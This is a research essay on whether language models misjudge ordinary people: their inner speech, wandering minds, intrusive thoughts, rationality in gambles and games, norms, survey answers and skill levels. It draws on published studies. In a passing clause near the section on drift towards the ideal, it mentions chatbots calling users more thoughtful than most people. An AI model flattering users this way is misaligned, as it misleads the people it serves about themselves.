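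Two studies of reading show how much results can differ between methods. Moore and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave 1,233 people a short passage, interrupted them once with a beep after 30 to 90 seconds, and asked whether they had experienced inner speech just before it. About 59% said yes. Brouwers and colleagues, including Hurlburt, trained 16 people for four days and then beeped them while they read whole short stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway. These readers were inwardly speaking the text in only 3% of samples. The studies didn't measure quite the same thing, since a reader can speak inwardly without speaking the text, but that seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

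Hurlburt thinks that untrained people answer from their beliefs about themselves, and that they describe experiences as speech even when no speech occurred. Someone who reports "saying to myself" that a man was a jerk often turns out, when questioned, to have only felt angry. The readers in the larger study may also have spoken the on-screen question to themselves and counted that as inner speech. Even a sample of 1,233 can't correct for a mistake that most people make. But he concedes that his own team could have led people to underreport inner speech, and that no one can prove from the data that it didn't. He would like independent researchers to repeat the work.

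Brain scans offer a partial check. *Inner experience in the scanner* (Kühn, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2014) describes Lara, another of the five people in Berlin. Hurlburt classified 36 of her moments in the scanner before anyone had analysed the scans. In the eight he classified as inner speaking, brain areas associated with speech were more active than in the others, so she probably was talking to herself at those moments. Eight moments from one person can't show how often people in general talk to themselves.

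Schwitzgebel doubts introspection itself, not only the choice of method. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect calmly on it. For instance, he can sincerely look for anger in himself about the washing-up and find none, while his wife can see from his face that he is angry.

Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is that people overestimate how much they see clearly. Most think they see a large part of their desk clearly at any one time, but if they fix their eyes on a point and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they can't identify it until it is almost in the centre. He suspects they make this mistake because, whenever they wonder whether the stapler on their desk is clear, they look at it. Inner speech could produce a similar illusion, because someone who stops to ask whether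 she is talking to herself will probably ask in words, and will therefore find some.

That would support Hurlburt's suspicion of questionnaires, but Schwitzgebel isn't convinced that training solves the problem. For their joint book, *Describing Inner Experience*, the two recruited a volunteer called Melanie. Hurlburt argued that better methods make accurate accounts of inner experience possible, while Schwitzgebel argued that any introspective report is prone to error. Hurlburt and colleagues reply to a related objection, that even a few seconds' delay could turn a memory into an invention. They say anyone who takes that seriously should exclude all first-person reports from science, a position they consider defensible but misguided.

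So the figure of about a quarter for inner speaking is more open to dispute than the claim that people can be badly wrong about themselves. After her training, Jane estimated that inner speech had taken up 22.5% of another five-minute rest. She may have learned to notice her experience, or her interviewers may have talked her into the new estimate. Either way, her two descriptions of her mind can hardly both be right, though she seems to have given both sincerely.

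### Sincere text can still be wrong

Before she took part in the study, Jane could have written an honest blog post saying that the voice in her head never stops. A language model trained on many posts like hers would learn people's theories about their minds, which may differ a good deal from what they would report when prompted by a beeper.

This is a different problem from silence or self-presentation, which change how many reports of an experience reach the corpus. Here people report one experience as another. Suppose, with invented numbers for the mistakes, that people are speaking inwardly at 26% of moments and always describe those correctly, but also describe half of all other moments as talking to themselves. Then the share of moments that they describe as inner speech is

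0.26 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 63%.

Collecting more text from the same people would leave the figure at 63%.

Writing may make matters worse, because an author can convey a wordless thought only in words. A novelist with Benito as a character might well write, "They're going to drop those, he thought." The verb "think" is also unreliable. Hurlburt and colleagues have concluded that when people say "I was thinking", the experience often wasn't a thought in any ordinary sense, and may have been an itch or the greyness of a piece of plastic.

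Words for frequency have a similar weakness. Heavey and colleagues observe that "often" can mean several times a day when people talk about brushing their teeth and a few times a year when they talk about hurricanes. The employee who says she often worries that her colleagues will find her out could mean either. She may not know how often she worries, since nobody has used a beeper to sample her thoughts.

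These errors could affect which people a model describes as unusual. A user might tell a chatbot that she talks to herself only about a quarter of the time. Her figure would be about two and a half standard deviations below the average estimate among Heavey's students (the standard deviation was 17 percentage points). If their estimates follow a bell curve, about one student in 150 would give a figure that low. In the earlier sampling study, she would be average. If Hurlburt is right, a chatbot that told her she had a rare kind of mind would be mistaking an unusual self-description for an unusual mind.

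Hurlburt's papers are also on the web, so a model can learn about the dispute. People's theories about themselves are worth learning too, since users will describe themselves in the same terms, but it would be a mistake to treat those theories as measurements.

### Wandering minds

*A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010) used an iPhone app to contact 2,250 adults at random moments and ask whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. Their minds were wandering in 46.9% of samples overall, and in at least 30% of samples during every activity except making love. When their minds wandered, the topic was pleasant 42.5% of the time and unpleasant 26.5% of the time, so in about one in eight of all samples, people were thinking about something unpleasant and unrelated to what they were doing.

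Later estimates of mind wandering are lower. Kawashima, Hinuma and Tanaka (2023), in *Ecological momentary assessment of mind-wandering*, combined results from 16 articles and found an average of 34.5% (95% confidence interval 29.6% to 39.4%). *The brief mind wandering three-factor scale (BMW-3)* reports 33.6% from a week of prompts on people's phones. Song and Wang (2012), in *Mind Wandering in Chinese Daily Lives*, found mind wandering ubiquitous in a Chinese sample too.

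The studies that Kawashima and colleagues combined found very different rates of mind-wandering, partly because of how they were run. Rates were about ten percentage points higher in studies that used participants' own phones, as Killingsworth and Gilbert did, and lower in studies that interrupted people more often each day. People who expect another beep soon may watch their attention more closely. Still, a user who confesses that her mind wandered during a meeting is describing something that, on these figures, happens in a third to a half of waking moments.

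### Thoughts that nobody wants

Unwanted intrusive thoughts are a harder test, because people are more likely to be ashamed of them. They are thoughts, images or impulses that arrive uninvited, such as a sudden doubt about having locked the door. In *Part 1—you can run but you can't hide* (2014), Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues interviewed 777 university students in 13 countries on six continents, and 93.6% reported at least one such intrusion in the previous three months. Doubts were the most common, and repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, were the least.

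In a statement quoted by HuffPost (2014), Radomsky said that most people who have a passing thought of jumping off a balcony or a metro platform will dismiss it as strange or silly, while someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may take it as a sign of being suicidal. In his view, the thoughts seem the same in both groups, but people with OCD have them more often and find them more upsetting.

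In *The Mediating Role of Misinterpretations and Neutralizing Responses to Unwanted Intrusive Thoughts*, Pascual-Vera, Doron and colleagues (2025) found some support for this view among 625 adults in Turkey, Argentina, Israel and Spain, none of whom reported a recent mental health diagnosis. Participants with more frequent OCD-type intrusions also had more OCD symptoms, and how they interpreted the thoughts and tried to neutralise them statistically accounted for part of the link.

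In an early study by Rachman and de Silva, 99 of the 124 participants who weren't patients (80%) also reported obsessional thoughts, which they generally found easy to dismiss, according to *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life*. The higher figure from Radomsky and colleagues is based on students' memories of three months rather than on reports prompted by a beeper.

These percentages also answer a different question from those for mind wandering. If everyone had a 3% chance of an intrusion on any given day, independently of other days, the proportion who had at least one in 90 days would be

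1 − 0.97⁹⁰ ≈ 94%,

which is almost exactly what Radomsky and colleagues found. An experience can therefore be nearly universal over three months even if only three people in a hundred have it today. The real rate is probably higher for some people and lower for others. But anyone who calls such a thought rare has to say whether it is rare among people or among moments, and a user who has just had one will usually want to know about people.

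The content of a thought is a poor guide to whether it is a symptom of illness. *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life* describes a second study, in which Rachman and de Silva gave raters with clinical experience a mixture of obsessions from patients and from other people. The raters recognised the other people's obsessions fairly well but did badly on the patients', many of which evidently looked ordinary. The patients' obsessions lasted longer, came more often and were harder to dismiss. A chatbot that reads one sentence about a balcony has even less information than those raters, unless it asks how often the thought comes and how the user interprets it.

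Researchers still argue about how closely the ordinary and clinical versions are related. *Part 3. A question of perspective* (Clark, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2014) notes that some researchers reject the usual assumption that the two lie on one continuum. People who find the high figures reassuring are partly relying on that assumption, although the figures themselves don't depend on it.

### Averages that describe nobody

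Sampling also shows how much people differ. In the everyday samples from Berlin, inner seeing averaged 25%, but the five individual figures were 0%, 0%, 6%, 33% and 85%. Sensory awareness ranged from 6% to 94%, and feeling from 13% to 72%. A model that had learned all the averages could still predict most individuals poorly. Kühn and colleagues add that, according to Hurlburt's studies, many people speak inwardly never or only very rarely.

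Some people can't form mental images, a condition called aphantasia. But a person with no images in a few days of samples doesn't necessarily have it. Lara and Otto, the two people in Berlin who had none in everyday life, had them in 22% and 25% of their samples in the scanner. A user who says she never pictures anything might be unable to, might seldom do it, or might be mistaken, as Jane was.

No published study appears to have asked models for any of these frequencies. The closest is *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025), which is about how vivid mental images are. The researchers gave models questionnaires designed for people, with items such as picturing a rainbow, and sometimes told them to answer as someone with typical, weak or absent imagery. They then compared which imagined scenes were most central to the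 pattern of ratings and which ones clustered together. Different human populations gave similar results, but the models' results didn't match them. However, the instructions for typical imagery already told the models what most people can do, so the answers can't show what a model would assume by default.

If a model were asked directly how common inner speech is, its answer would be hard to interpret. An answer of 70% might come from people's descriptions of themselves, while 25% might only show that the model had memorized Hurlburt's findings. A better experiment would ask the model, without mentioning inner speech, to describe what a hundred ordinary people had in mind at random moments. Judges would then count how many of the descriptions included inner speech.

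## Do models take people to be more rational and better behaved than they are?

Models' guesses about what people choose are easier to check than their guesses about what people are thinking. Psychologists and economists have long recorded what people do when money is at stake, and several teams have asked models to predict those choices.

In these experiments, "rational" usually means choosing whatever earns the most on average, while a well-behaved person is fair, honest and moderate. The two can conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics. Each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both betray. A purely rational player who meets a stranger once will betray, while a well-behaved one will cooperate. A model that predicts that everyone will be rational should therefore make different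 mistakes from one that predicts that everyone will be well-behaved.

### Which lottery would people choose?

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give an example of a simple choice under risk. One lottery pays $10 with a probability of 60% and $2 otherwise. The other pays $7 with a probability of 80% and $1 otherwise. The expected value of each is the sum of its prizes multiplied by their probabilities:

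first lottery: 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $2 = $6.80

second lottery: 0.8 × $7 + 0.2 × $1 = $5.80

Someone who maximises expected value takes the first option. But some people will prefer the second because it gives them a better chance of winning the larger prize, and a model needs a roughly accurate estimate of how many in order to predict people well.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested five models from the first half of 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had already made. In the main experiment, the models predicted, either immediately or after reasoning step by step, which of two gambling machines a person would choose. The table shows how strongly their predictions correlated with a rule of always choosing the higher expected value and with people's actual choices, where 1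 is a perfect match.

| Model | With the rule, immediate | With the rule, step by step | With people, immediate | With people, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated 0.48 with the rule. After reasoning step by step, every model predicted more rational choices than people had made, and GPT-4o's predictions hardly departed from the rule.

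The immediate predictions were less rational than people's choices. To explain them, Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's answers. In the best account, GPT-4 Turbo treated people as roughly rational most of the time but ignored the probabilities in a minority of cases. The assumption of rationality therefore appeared clearly only when the models had a chance to calculate.

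Calculating step by step also made the predictions correlate more strongly with people's choices, though GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error rose. Its step-by-step predictions were all or nothing. If 60% of people choose the first machine, predicting that everyone will is right about the majority but off by 40 percentage points. All-or-nothing predictions aren't the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o's step-by-step answers still correlated 0.85 with the rule when Liu and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each machine.

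The wording of the task may have contributed too. The prompt described a person who chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to assume rationality. The payment scheme also made it sensible to break the rule sometimes. Participants received a bonus of 10% of their winnings, and no bonus if they lost. Suppose one machine pays a certain $2, while another gives an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. The first has the higher expected value, at $2 against $1, but its expected bonus is only 20 cents, against 60 cents for the second. A person who wants the most money should therefore break the rule and choose the second machine.

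Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions for men and women of various ages correlated 0.96–0.97 with the rule and 0.53–0.55 with real human choices. For the monkey, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.63, so its predictions for the monkey matched real human choices better than its predictions for people did. GPT-4o could predict less rational behaviour, but it didn't do so when asked about ordinary adults.

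### Solving the problem on other people's behalf

The models may have worked out the best choice and then attributed it to the person. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o reason and then choose for itself, its choices correlated 0.93 with the rule, almost the same as its predictions for other people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* found something similar outside gambling. It asked 35 models whether they agreed with thousands of everyday statements and whether most people would, and most of the models almost always gave the same answer to both questions.

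If a model predicts people's answers by giving its own, it will predict more rational answers as its arithmetic improves, even if neither the training text nor post-training changes. The table fits this explanation, since the larger Llama model followed the rule more closely than the smaller one.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may take people to be more rational than they are because blog posts, news articles and books go through rounds of editing that remove mistakes and faulty reasoning, leaving too few examples in the training data. The experiments didn't test this. A test would need models that differed only in how much edited text they were trained on, and all five models had also been through post-training.

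People seem to make a similar assumption about one another. In a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, someone who picks a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four other sweets probably likes black ones a lot, but if only one bag was available, taking it reveals nothing about the person's preferences. Participants' rankings correlated 0.98 with those of a model of rational choice. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated 0.97 with the participants', though the correlation fell to 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

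The rational model here was much less demanding than maximising expected value. It gave an option with total value *U* a probability proportional to exp(*U*), so people usually choose what they like best, but not always. You can believe this about a friend and still expect her to misjudge a lottery. A 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which Liu and colleagues cite, is more relevant. It found that people expect others' gambles to be less cautious, or less reckless, than their own, and so closer to the expected-value rule. If people describe one another as more rational than they are, a model could learn the assumption from unedited text.

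### Playing too cleverly

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average wins. Take two-thirds as the fraction. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22. After *k* steps of this reasoning the guess is

50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*,

which approaches zero. But perfect reasoning can lose. If the others average 33 in a large group, 22 wins, and a player who has gone five steps and picked 7 has credited them with too much thought.

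In *Strategizing with AI*, Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov (2024) had language models play this game. The models played "too smart" and lost, whether their supposed opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists, according to the press release *AI overestimates how smart people are, according to HSE economists* (24 December 2025). The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of GPT-4o among the models tested.

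With two players, the lower number always wins, so zero can never lose. *Strategizing with AI* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that the models missed this. The game is also so well known that a low guess may come from the textbook solution rather than from what the model expects its opponents to do.

A model's own choices are even weaker evidence of how it sees people, but they matter if models use them to predict what others will do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (US National Bureau of Economic Research, January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave 12 models classic questions that reveal human biases. For one of these questions, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants that they had received $1,000 and could either take another $500 or gamble on an even chance of another $1,000. Most took the $500. When told instead that they had received $2,000 and could either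 lose $500 or gamble on an even chance of losing $1,000, most gambled. Yet both versions offer the same final outcomes, a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

On six questions about preferences like this one, larger and newer models gave the typical human answer more often. Claude 3 Opus gave it on four, Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to draw conclusions from evidence, larger and newer models gave the rational answer more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

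The preference results seem to conflict with GPT-4o's nearly perfect choices between gambles. One possible reason is that many books and articles repeat Kahneman and Tversky's questions along with the usual answers, while Liu and colleagues used thousands of less familiar gambles. Bini and colleagues instead conjecture, without testing it, that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, and that larger models answer belief questions more rationally because they have more data and computing capacity. If both conjectures are right, a model that predicts people's answers from its own would overestimate how well they reason from evidence more than it overestimates how consistently they choose. All the models in both papers are now at least two generations old, and no one appears to have published a retest of either set of experiments on current models.

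### What base models predict better

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of open-weight models to separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training. Each pair was a base model and its post-trained version from the same developer. They gave both models the rules of a game and its history up to the point where a real person had made a decision, then recorded the probability each model assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison.

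The main test used 10,050 decisions in games that could last several rounds. In the bargaining game, players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profited from every sale told a buyer whether a product was good, 20 times in a row. The test also included a price negotiation, and 10-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of a game about coordinating with a partner who has different tastes. Shapira and colleagues then tried single-round games, and lotteries without an opponent. They excluded pairs of models if neither predicted people even moderately well, or if either put too little probability on the possible answers.

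| Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-by-two games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-by-two games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the first four rows. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, base models' median lead in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, though only 0.11 in the repeated two-by-two games. Giving both models the same prompt format reduced the ratio of wins from nearly ten to one to about five to one. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not change the pattern.

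This is a serious problem for any explanation based on the corpus alone. If editing had removed the evidence of how people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, the base models would have lacked it too. Yet they had learned enough from text to predict these decisions better than the assistants built from them.

Shapira and colleagues think post-training teaches models to predict behaviour that people approve of. In theory, reinforcement learning that also penalises a model for straying from its base version leads to

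new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where a smaller β lets the rewards change the model more. Suppose a base model gives a 40% chance that a person will angrily reject a poor offer and 60% that she will accept it. If the rewards triple the weight on acceptance, its new probability is 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.4), or 82%. People may still reject such offers 40% of the time, but the model no longer expects it.

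The results don't establish this explanation, because a lower correlation shows only that the assistants predicted people less well, not that they expected too much kindness. Base models might also have predicted better because they are better at continuing a pattern. In the first round of bargaining, when there was no history to continue, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and base models won 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 and post-trained models 4. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much of the advantage comes from using the history and how much from modelling the opponent. The participants' opponents were language models, although the participants either weren't told this or knew only that it was possible.

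The last two rows of the table matter most for the earlier gambling results. Post-trained models predicted lotteries better than base models, so these data give no reason to think that post-training made models worse at predicting gambles. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated 0.62 with the choices that are rational under game theory. Post-trained models also followed those rational choices more closely than base models (0.41 against 0.28), which probably helped them, because assuming rationality can improve predictions when people are fairly rational.

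However, Shapira and colleagues measured the models' answer probabilities immediately, without letting them reason first, while GPT-4o was extremely rational only after reasoning step by step. Nobody seems to have compared base and post-trained models on the same gambles with reasoning allowed. The experiment would be possible, because base models can produce such reasoning if the prompt includes worked examples.

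Post-training doesn't cause every error, either. Murthy, Ullman and Hu compared how much simulated people differ from one another in models with and without post-training, in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. They conclude that post-training reduces this diversity, but even the models without it were less diverse than humans.

### Does "typical" drift towards the ideal?

A model may know the average and still give a more virtuous figure when asked for whatever comes to mind. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, tested this by asking for three numbers in separate conversations. For television, for instance, they asked how many hours a day people watch on average, how many would be ideal, and what number first came to mind. The drift towards the ideal is

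(average − first number) / (average − ideal).

The score is 0 when the first number equals the average and 1 when it equals the ideal. In one run, GPT-4 put the average at 3.5 hours and the ideal at 2. Its first number was 2.5, two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

For a cleaner test, they invented a hobby called "glubbing", so that no model could have learned about it from text. They gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 45 hours. In one version, the prompt explained that glubbing was good for people's health and gave higher grades to those who did more of it. In another version, doing less was better. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both. But when asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers that shifted towards the hours with better grades.

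This experiment shows that a model can know an average without using it. The model had the complete data, so missing evidence can't explain the shift. But the prompt also stressed that doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible, and the model may have taken that as a hint about the number wanted. People show a similar shift in the experiments that inspired this one, so a model could have learned it from human text.

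The evidence from real habits is less convincing. In *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), an early version of the paper, GPT-4's first number fell on the ideal side of its stated average for 24 of 36 topics. But many of those numbers make no sense in their units. The first number for calories in a day averaged 3.7, although GPT-4 put the average at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000. The first number averaged 3.2 for hours of sleep and 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat in an exam. Of the 36 answers, 32 lay between 2 and 6.

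GPT-4 apparently often just gave a small number. Most of the topics were things people should do less of, such as lying or swearing, so a small number usually falls on the ideal side. A program that always answered "3" would have landed on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 topics, two more than GPT-4.

The published study, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), is much broader. According to its web page, it covers 500 concepts and 15 models, and the drift increased with model size and with post-training. When GPT-4 played a doctor, the recovery times it suggested tended to be shorter than the averages it gave. Testing more concepts makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't remove any preference the models have for small numbers. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on whether the sampled answers are plausible in their units. Sivaprasad and colleagues haven't settled whether the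 ideals come from the corpus or from post-training.

If the drift is real, models will treat ordinary lapses, such as sleeping too little or losing one's temper, as unusual. A model that overestimates how accurately competent people judge their own competence might also treat the worried employee's fear as odd. But the drift couldn't explain why chatbots call users more thoughtful than most people, because a model that overestimates how thoughtful people are should be less likely to rate a user above them.

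### What current models know about populations

Current models often estimate survey results well. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well, by asking how many randomly chosen people one would have to interview to get an equally accurate estimate. If *V* is the average variance of a single person's answer and *G* is the model's average squared error, then the model is worth

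*r* = *V* / *G* respondents.

Researchers gave 16 models a description of a population and asked them to estimate the percentage choosing each answer to 961 older survey questions. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a random sample of 23 respondents, and GPT-6 Astra was as accurate as a sample of 21. On 250 questions from polls in October and November 2026, after all the models had finished training, the equivalent sample sizes ranged from 7 to 49. When opinion splits 60–40, a random sample of 23 people typically misses by about ten percentage points, and a sample of 49 by about seven.

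That is a small sample by pollsters' standards but a useful amount of knowledge about strangers. Guessing that every answer is equally popular was worth only 4 respondents on the older surveys, and using another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10. Claude Fable 5.2 may have remembered some of the older survey results, since it was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a famous American study, and between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes. Its accuracy also varied between questions, with the worst tenth accounting for half of its squared error.

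The models made similar mistakes. Combining all 16 gave an estimate worth 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues think the models probably draw on much the same public record and miss the same information. The best model was also worth only 13 to 17 respondents on the surveys of populations underrepresented online. Both findings would be expected if gaps in public text cause part of the error, though similar post-training could also produce shared mistakes.

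Other evidence is also favourable. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) cites research in which simulated Americans predicted the results of survey experiments about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of thousands of lay people. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) cites a finding that models estimate everyday American norms more accurately than most Americans do.

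Eriksson and colleagues' own study went beyond the United States. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how acceptable 15 everyday behaviours would be in 10 situations, and GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average ratings. All four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Their estimates of acceptability were also too low, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a five-point range. The models therefore overestimated how strict people are, and might present a harmless breach of manners as more serious than the people around would find it.

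The models were best at identifying which societies were more permissive when the behavior was kissing or flirting, and did poorly when it was talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about vulgarity. That would be a form of reporting bias, because few people have reason to write about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper.

Not all current models overestimate how sensible people are. Huang and Lee gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and had the models predict how they had answered a question about whether vaccines are safe. Of the respondents, 70% agreed, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, most of them strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash got the average nearly right but put 63% of people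 in a single category. All three almost entirely missed the people who were neutral. On a second question, about federal oversight of vaccine safety, 43% of people had a great deal of confidence, but the models put only 5% to 28% of them in that group.

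## Do models overestimate what ordinary people can do?

A model that estimates opinion poll results well may still be wrong about what people can do. The best evidence on what adults can do comes from the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. For the survey, 31 countries and regions tested people aged 16 to 65 on everyday reading and arithmetic. The table shows the average share of adults at each level and a typical numeracy task for that level. The shares come from *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

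| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | A numeracy task at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | 8.6% | Add up the moving boxes needed for five rooms, with no number above ten |
| 1 | 17.1% | 16.3% | Find the total length of a three-day bike tour from each day's distance |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | Find the three largest kinds of spending in a budgeting app and rank them |
| 3 | 30.9% | 30.6% | Decide from a table of zoo visitors when extra staff at the gates would help most |
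| 4 | 10.6% | 12.2% | Work out how long an electric car takes to repay its higher price |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.7% | Choose the best graph to relate pilots' salaries to their flying hours |

The tasks come from the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*. In one literacy task below Level 1, people read a very short text message from a bank and say how long a code is valid. Questions for the weakest readers are even simpler. The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* gives the example of asking whether "A comfortable pillow is soft and rocky" makes sense.

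About a quarter of adults score at or below Level 1 in each subject, and 31% do so in at least one of the two, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*. The share with a low score in at least one is 13% in Japan, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. Some low scorers are immigrants who may read well in another language. But only 1.6 of the 31 percentage points come from people who couldn't take the test because of a language barrier and whose scores the OECD had to estimate.

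People can sometimes complete tasks above their own level. Someone with a literacy score of 250, slightly below the average of 260, has about a 90% chance of completing a Level 1 task, 67% at Level 2, 40% at Level 3 and 7% at Level 4. A realistic picture of an ordinary adult therefore includes many tasks that she sometimes gets right. Few people would reliably manage the electric-car sum, though, so a chatbot that assumes anyone can do it will underrate a user who does.

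### Finished work by people who know the subject

Someone who knew people only from the web would expect them to do much better. An online explanation of the electric-car sum usually comes from a person who can do it, has checked it and deleted the false starts. People who can't do it rarely publish their attempts, and adults below Level 1 in literacy presumably publish little writing.

Suppose, using invented page counts, that adults at or below Level 1 in literacy publish one page each, those at Level 2 three, those at Level 3 nine, and those at Levels 4 and 5 27. The 12% of adults at Levels 4 and 5 would then write 44% of the pages, and the 26% at or below Level 1 would write less than 4%.

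Training text also contains evidence of failure. Students post homework they can't do, teachers list common mistakes, and the OECD publishes its results online. Yet human experts have plenty of such evidence and still misjudge beginners. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) cites research on this "expert blind spot", which leads experts to overlook misconceptions and overestimate what beginners already know. When experts write that a step is obvious, a model trained on that text can learn to overestimate beginners too.

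### Which questions do students find hard?

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen et al., December 2025) tested whether 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, could judge how difficult exam questions are for people. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge tests of English reading, and both halves of the SAT, an American college admission test. Results from real candidates had established how hard each question was. The models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated its difficulty. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that a model put the questions in exactly the right order and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the right one.

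| Exam | Questions | Average correlation | Best model's correlation | Hardest third that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 32.2% |

The overall average was 0.28. The oldest small models did worst, with Llama 2 7B at 0.04, but beyond a certain point more ability didn't help. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The stronger models also agreed with one another more than with the results from real candidates, so their errors were partly systematic.

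These correlations, like those for Facebook profiles, can't show a general overestimate. Li and colleagues looked for one separately and found that advanced models' estimates clustered towards the easy end. That suggests overestimation, but the difficulty scales weren't percentages of candidates, so a low rating is weaker evidence than a wrong percentage would be.

They then told the models to answer the questions as a weak, average or strong student. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell from 92.4% to 91.4% when it played a weak student, while GPT-4o's score on the medical exam rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Li and colleagues deliberately told the models little about what a weak student is like and gave no examples of real mistakes. Averaging each model's difficulty estimates over the roles did raise the overall correlation to 0.35, which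 the researchers attributed to averaging out noise rather than to successful imitation.

Their name for the problem is the curse of knowledge, a phrase that the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber used in a 1989 paper about people who can't ignore what they know when predicting the judgements of people who don't know it. To measure it in models, Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted a standard formula from educational testing:

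P(model *m* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θₘ* − *βᵢ*)))

Here *θ* is a model's ability and *β* is a question's difficulty for models. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The resulting values of *β* correlated with human difficulty at 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the exam, so the models' own successes and failures would have been a poor guide to which questions people find hard.

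But the models' difficulty estimates hardly reflected those successes and failures either. On average, a model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right only 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. So the curse in these models didn't come simply from rating questions as easy for everyone when the models could answer them.

### Playing a child and knowing about children

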